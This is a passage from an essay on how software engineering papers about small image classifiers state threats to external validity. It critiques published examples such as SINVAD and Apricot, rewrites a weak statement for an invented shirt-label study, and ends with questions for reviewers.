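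After any failure to repeat a finding, its defenders can use "limited scope" as an excuse by pointing to some difference between the two experiments and saying that it must have mattered. Their explanation is more convincing if it predicts something that nobody has tested yet. Frankle and colleagues' idea that tickets need stable training did this reasonably well. It implied that rewinding should help in networks where the original method had failed, and at roughly the point where training becomes stable. Both predictions held in ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. If rewinding had made no difference, stability would only have described which experiments had worked.

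## Writing and judging the validity statement

Most readers will never repeat an experiment, so they rely on the researchers to tell them how far its findings apply. Software engineering papers usually cover this near the end, in a section called "Threats to validity". Some of these sections help readers judge the findings, but many are so general that they would fit almost any paper.

### Published examples

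In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) introduced a tool that generates realistic test images. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses a picture into a list of numbers and turns such lists back into pictures. The tool searches over these lists instead of the pixels, so its results usually still look like digits. They tested it on small CNNs trained on MNIST and SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. In the threats section, they say they used few architectures "for convenience", chose small datasets "mostly out of convenience", and have not verified that the results generalise.

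This is candid, but it doesn't explain what might go wrong. The section also leaves out a question of construct validity. To test whether the tool could find a network's weak spots, Kang and colleagues mixed up the labels of zeros and ones. The tool picked up the change sooner than the ordinary test images did. But people rarely confuse a zero with a one, so the experiment doesn't show how the tool would handle more natural mistakes, such as fours labelled as nines. They also say they used at least 1,000 images to deal with randomness, but this doesn't address variation between training runs, because they trained only one network for each proportion of mixed labels.

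Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, later tried SINVAD and three similar tools on larger networks. They started from images that each network classified correctly, and counted how often a tool could turn one into an image that the network got wrong:

| Tool | LeNet-5, MNIST | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | EfficientNetB3, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
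| AdvGAN | 99.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| SINVAD | 89.0% | 52.3% | 100% (invalid images) |
| DeepHunter | 71.4% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepFault | 1.0% | 90.0% | 42.6% |

SINVAD's 100% on ImageNet is a failure. The team couldn't adapt its VAE to the larger pictures, and it produced invalid images, some plain black. The threat that Kang and colleagues had disclosed was therefore real for the tool as they published it. They had also suggested replacing the VAE with a more powerful generative model, which might still work. Among the other three tools, the ranking on ImageNet is the reverse of the ranking on MNIST, though AdvGAN and DeepHunter are close on ImageNet.

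In their section on threats to validity, Mzoughi and colleagues point to the variety of their models and datasets. That variety was worthwhile because it exposed the reversal. But they tested only one network per dataset, so they can't tell whether the architecture, the image size or the content of the pictures caused the reversal.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 methods for repairing trained networks. It uses five pairs of networks and datasets, from LeNet-5 on MNIST to DenseNet121 on ImageNet, and justifies the choice by citing earlier papers that had used them. It concludes that current methods work better on small models. Its main example is Apricot, which repaired over 70% of LeNet-5's errors on MNIST but only 2.62% of ResNet-18's errors on CIFAR10S, a version of CIFAR-10 with some of the colour removed. On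 ImageNet, Apricot lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

The first two networks also differed greatly in accuracy, which the section on threats doesn't mention. LeNet-5 was 97.9% accurate on 5,000 test images, so it made about 105 errors. ResNet-18 was 65.5% accurate on 10,000 images, so it made about 3,450. Apricot repaired about 75 errors in LeNet-5 (70%) and about 90 in ResNet-18 (2.62%). It also broke about 20 correct predictions in LeNet-5 and 133 in ResNet-18, so it did perform worse on the larger network. But much of the fall in the repair rate comes from ResNet-18 having far more errors to begin with.

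Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) give the most specific disclosure in *Modularizing while Training*, where they trained CNNs to be easy to split into one module per class. They say they tested only CNNs, left out ImageNet because of the computing power it needs, and did not consider models that "are not highly accurate". They leave these cases to future work.

Qi and colleagues could also have said whether a larger dataset might make the result better or worse. When they reassembled modules to recognise two classes, they lost no accuracy on average relative to the full network. With six or more classes they lost about one percentage point, and the loss was usually greater on CIFAR-10 than on the easier SVHN. They suggest that harder tasks need more of the network's parameters. If so, the loss could well be larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

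### What the usual responses achieve

Researchers tend to respond to doubts about external validity in the same few ways, and some of these do much more than others.

| Response | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|
| Varied networks and datasets | Reduces it, if they vary in a way that matters for the target |
| A narrower claim | Reduces it, if the abstract is narrower too |
| Future work | Discloses it, if the researchers name what they didn't test |
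| Public code | Neither reduces nor discloses it |
| Widely used networks and datasets | Neither reduces nor discloses it |

Adding variety to a study helps only with the conditions that vary. For example, three collections of neat, centred pictures provide no evidence about blurred pictures from a production line. Researchers also need to report each result separately, because an average doesn't show how much the results differ. DeepFault's average score in the table of test tools is 44.5%, but its individual scores range from 1% to 90%.

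Narrowing a claim works because it removes the part the researchers can't support. But many people read only the abstract. SINVAD's abstract is about the robustness of deep neural networks in general, and readers learn only in the section on threats that nobody had checked other architectures.

Leaving a test to future work is reasonable when the test would take a lot of resources. Qi and colleagues had a good reason to put off ImageNet, but they could have produced a less accurate CNN by stopping training early, which takes less computing power than the experiments they ran. Qi had already studied weak CNNs in the earlier work on patching them.

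Public code mainly protects internal validity, because other people can find mistakes in it. It also lets a company repeat the experiment on its own production model. Until somebody does, releasing the code doesn't make the finding any more likely to hold for production models.

### Why "widely used" is not evidence

A dataset can become popular because it is free, downloads quickly, needs only one graphics card for training and has published scores to compare against. MNIST would have these advantages whether or not it resembled the images that companies classify, so its popularity is almost no evidence that it resembles them.

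Citing earlier papers that used the same small model doesn't help unless one of them tested whether it resembles production models. LeNet appeared in 50 of the 89 studies of coverage testing that Guo and colleagues surveyed, but using LeNet doesn't test whether it is a good proxy. If it differs from production models in a way that matters, all 50 studies could be wrong in the same direction.

There is still a good case for standard networks and datasets, as You and colleagues argue. Before their study, researchers had tested Apricot only on CIFAR-10, another repair method only on MNIST, and a third only on a rarely used driving dataset, so nobody could tell from the results which method was best. You and colleagues also cite interviews in which practitioners gave these inconsistent tests as one reason for not trusting repair methods. Published scores also help researchers catch mistakes,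 since a LeNet-5 that reaches only 90% on MNIST has probably been badly trained.

A dataset that lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones often won't resemble the production task, so a study may need two datasets. A study of methods for repairing factory inspection classifiers could use CIFAR-10 to compare its results with earlier ones, and a small set of pictures of defective products to see whether the methods rank the same way on that kind of task. The researchers should say which purpose each dataset serves.

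### How well papers report threats

Sections on threats to validity are common in software engineering but far from universal. A review of one narrow field, *The impact of Use Cases in real-world software development projects* (2019), found that only 15 of 47 papers reported any threats. Robillard (2015) suggests that a few empirical researchers pioneered these sections in the 1990s and that the habit may simply have spread. He thinks they often work very well, but warns that requiring them may just produce boilerplate.

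Verdecchia, Engstrom and colleagues (2023) argue in *Threats to validity in software engineering research* that researchers often treat threats as an afterthought, and that many threats sections are "laundry-lists" with little connection to the study at hand. Their article is a critical essay, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

Sjøberg and Bergersen (2023), in *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, examined 83 articles about experiments with people, published in five leading software engineering journals from 2015 to 2019. They divided the text on construct validity into short segments and found that three-fifths of the segments were about something else. Two-thirds of the articles discussed construct validity without using the definition they had given.

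The papers on image classifiers have similar problems. You and colleagues list randomness as a threat to construct validity, although it mainly affects statistical validity. Mzoughi and colleagues discuss their choice of datasets under both external and conclusion validity. A researcher who files a threat under the wrong heading may also choose the wrong remedy, such as repeating an experiment three times when the problem is a badly chosen measure.

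*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 surveys of evaluation failures in machine learning fields such as computer vision, language processing and recommender systems. It separates failures within a benchmark, such as weak baselines and overused test sets, from failures in applying the benchmark's results to a wider problem. Because it reviews surveys, the count of 107 indicates how widely researchers have noticed these failures, not what share of papers has them.

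*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly. In more than half, the researchers tested a system only in the laboratory and didn't discuss its practical limitations. The sample is small and comes from another field, but all the papers had passed review at selective conferences.

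In *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards* (2018), Gren criticises shallow lists of the four standard threat categories at the end of a paper, and argues that a well-written method section should already make the threats clear. *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) recommends separating limitations that researchers chose from threats they couldn't fully remove, and discussing how likely those threats are to affect the results. Using only MNIST for convenience would be a limitation in this sense.

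In *Evidence Tetris in the Pixelated World of Validity Threats* (2024), Wyrich and Apel want each research field to collect the threats its papers discuss most often and bring together the evidence on them. Some of that evidence exists for small image classifiers. Tuggener and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.10 between the rankings of CNN designs on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, so a researcher who ranks designs on CIFAR-10 can cite that result instead of writing that the ranking "may not generalise" to ImageNet.

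### Rewriting a weak statement

The researchers in the invented shirt-label study might write this:

> We used small CNNs and a single dataset, so our results may not generalise to other models and datasets. To mitigate this threat, we chose a dataset widely used in the literature. We have released our code and plan to study larger models in future work.

All of this may be true, but it is no use to the website's engineers, who have to decide whether to pay staff to correct the sellers' labels. Suppose the company lends the researchers a sample of its photographs in which sellers have mislabelled 20% of the shirts, along with a corrected set of labels. The researchers run one more experiment and write this instead:

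> We want to know how much sellers' wrong shirt labels raise the error rate on coats in the website's classifier, which has 100 million parameters. Randomly relabelling 20% of the shirts in Fashion-MNIST raised coat errors by 8, 4 and 2 percentage points in CNNs with 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million parameters. If this trend continues, the rise at 100 million will be about 0.5 to 1.2 points. Besides size, our experiment differs from the website in three ways. Sellers mislabel mainly shirts that look like T-shirts, which could make the effect larger or smaller. The website's pictures are in colour, which makes coats easier to recognise and should reduce the effect. Its classifier also trains on several million pictures, and the extra correctly labelled coats should reduce the effect further. To test the label pattern and colour together, we trained CNNs with 1 million parameters on the website's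 photographs, 80 with the sellers' labels and 80 with corrected ones. The sellers' labels raised coat errors by 4 points, compared with 2 in Fashion-MNIST. If the effect also doubles at full size, the rise will be about 1 to 2.4 points. We have not tested the effect of a larger training set. Our estimate is too high if correcting the labels lowers the website's coat errors by less than 0.7 points, averaged over four training runs on each set of labels.

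The extra experiment doubled the estimate, which general caution would not have done. The engineers' main concern should now be the size of the training set, whose effect they could study by training small networks on progressively larger samples of photographs.

The limit of 0.7 points follows from the earlier assumption about noise in the website's classifier, which gave a standard error of 0.14 points for four runs on each set of labels. If the measured improvement is 0.7 points, its 95% interval extends up to about 0.97, just below the predicted range. With only one run on each set, the researchers would need a limit of about 0.45.

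Researchers who can't get any of the website's photographs can't make this check, but they can still name the differences and say how each one might change the result. They should claim only that wrong shirt labels *can* harm the recognition of coats, and leave the estimate for the website out of the abstract.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can save time by asking these questions in order, since a poor answer to an early one may make the later ones pointless.

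1. **What do the researchers claim, and about which models?** A claim that something can happen needs far less support than an estimate of its size. If the target is only "deep neural networks", the reviewer should ask for a more precise one.
2. **Is the result reliable for the small networks themselves?** The reviewer should check what the researchers repeated. Mzoughi and colleagues ran each experiment ten times on different images, but always with the same trained network, so their results don't show how much a newly trained one would differ.
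3. **Does the induced defect represent the real problem?** Two networks with the same accuracy can make quite different errors, and a larger proxy won't fix a badly chosen defect.
4. **Which differences between the proxy and the target could change this result?** A complete list would be endless. In a study of repair methods, the accuracy of the original network should be near the top.
5. **Which way would each difference push the result?** If every important difference would make an effect smaller, the figure from the small networks is a rough upper limit, which may be all an engineer needs. If the directions are unknown, the figure is much less useful.
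6. **What did the researchers do about the most serious difference?** Choosing a popular dataset doesn't count. A reviewer can fairly ask for a size series or a second dataset with the target's number of classes, but should have a strong reason before asking for dozens of training runs on a production-sized model.
7. **What result would show that the claim is wrong?** If the researchers could explain away any failure as a difference in scale, they haven't made a definite claim about the target.
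8. **Do the title and abstract claim more than the answers support?** If they do, the researchers can narrow them without running anything. This is often a better request than one more experiment on a slightly larger dataset that resembles the target no more closely than the first.
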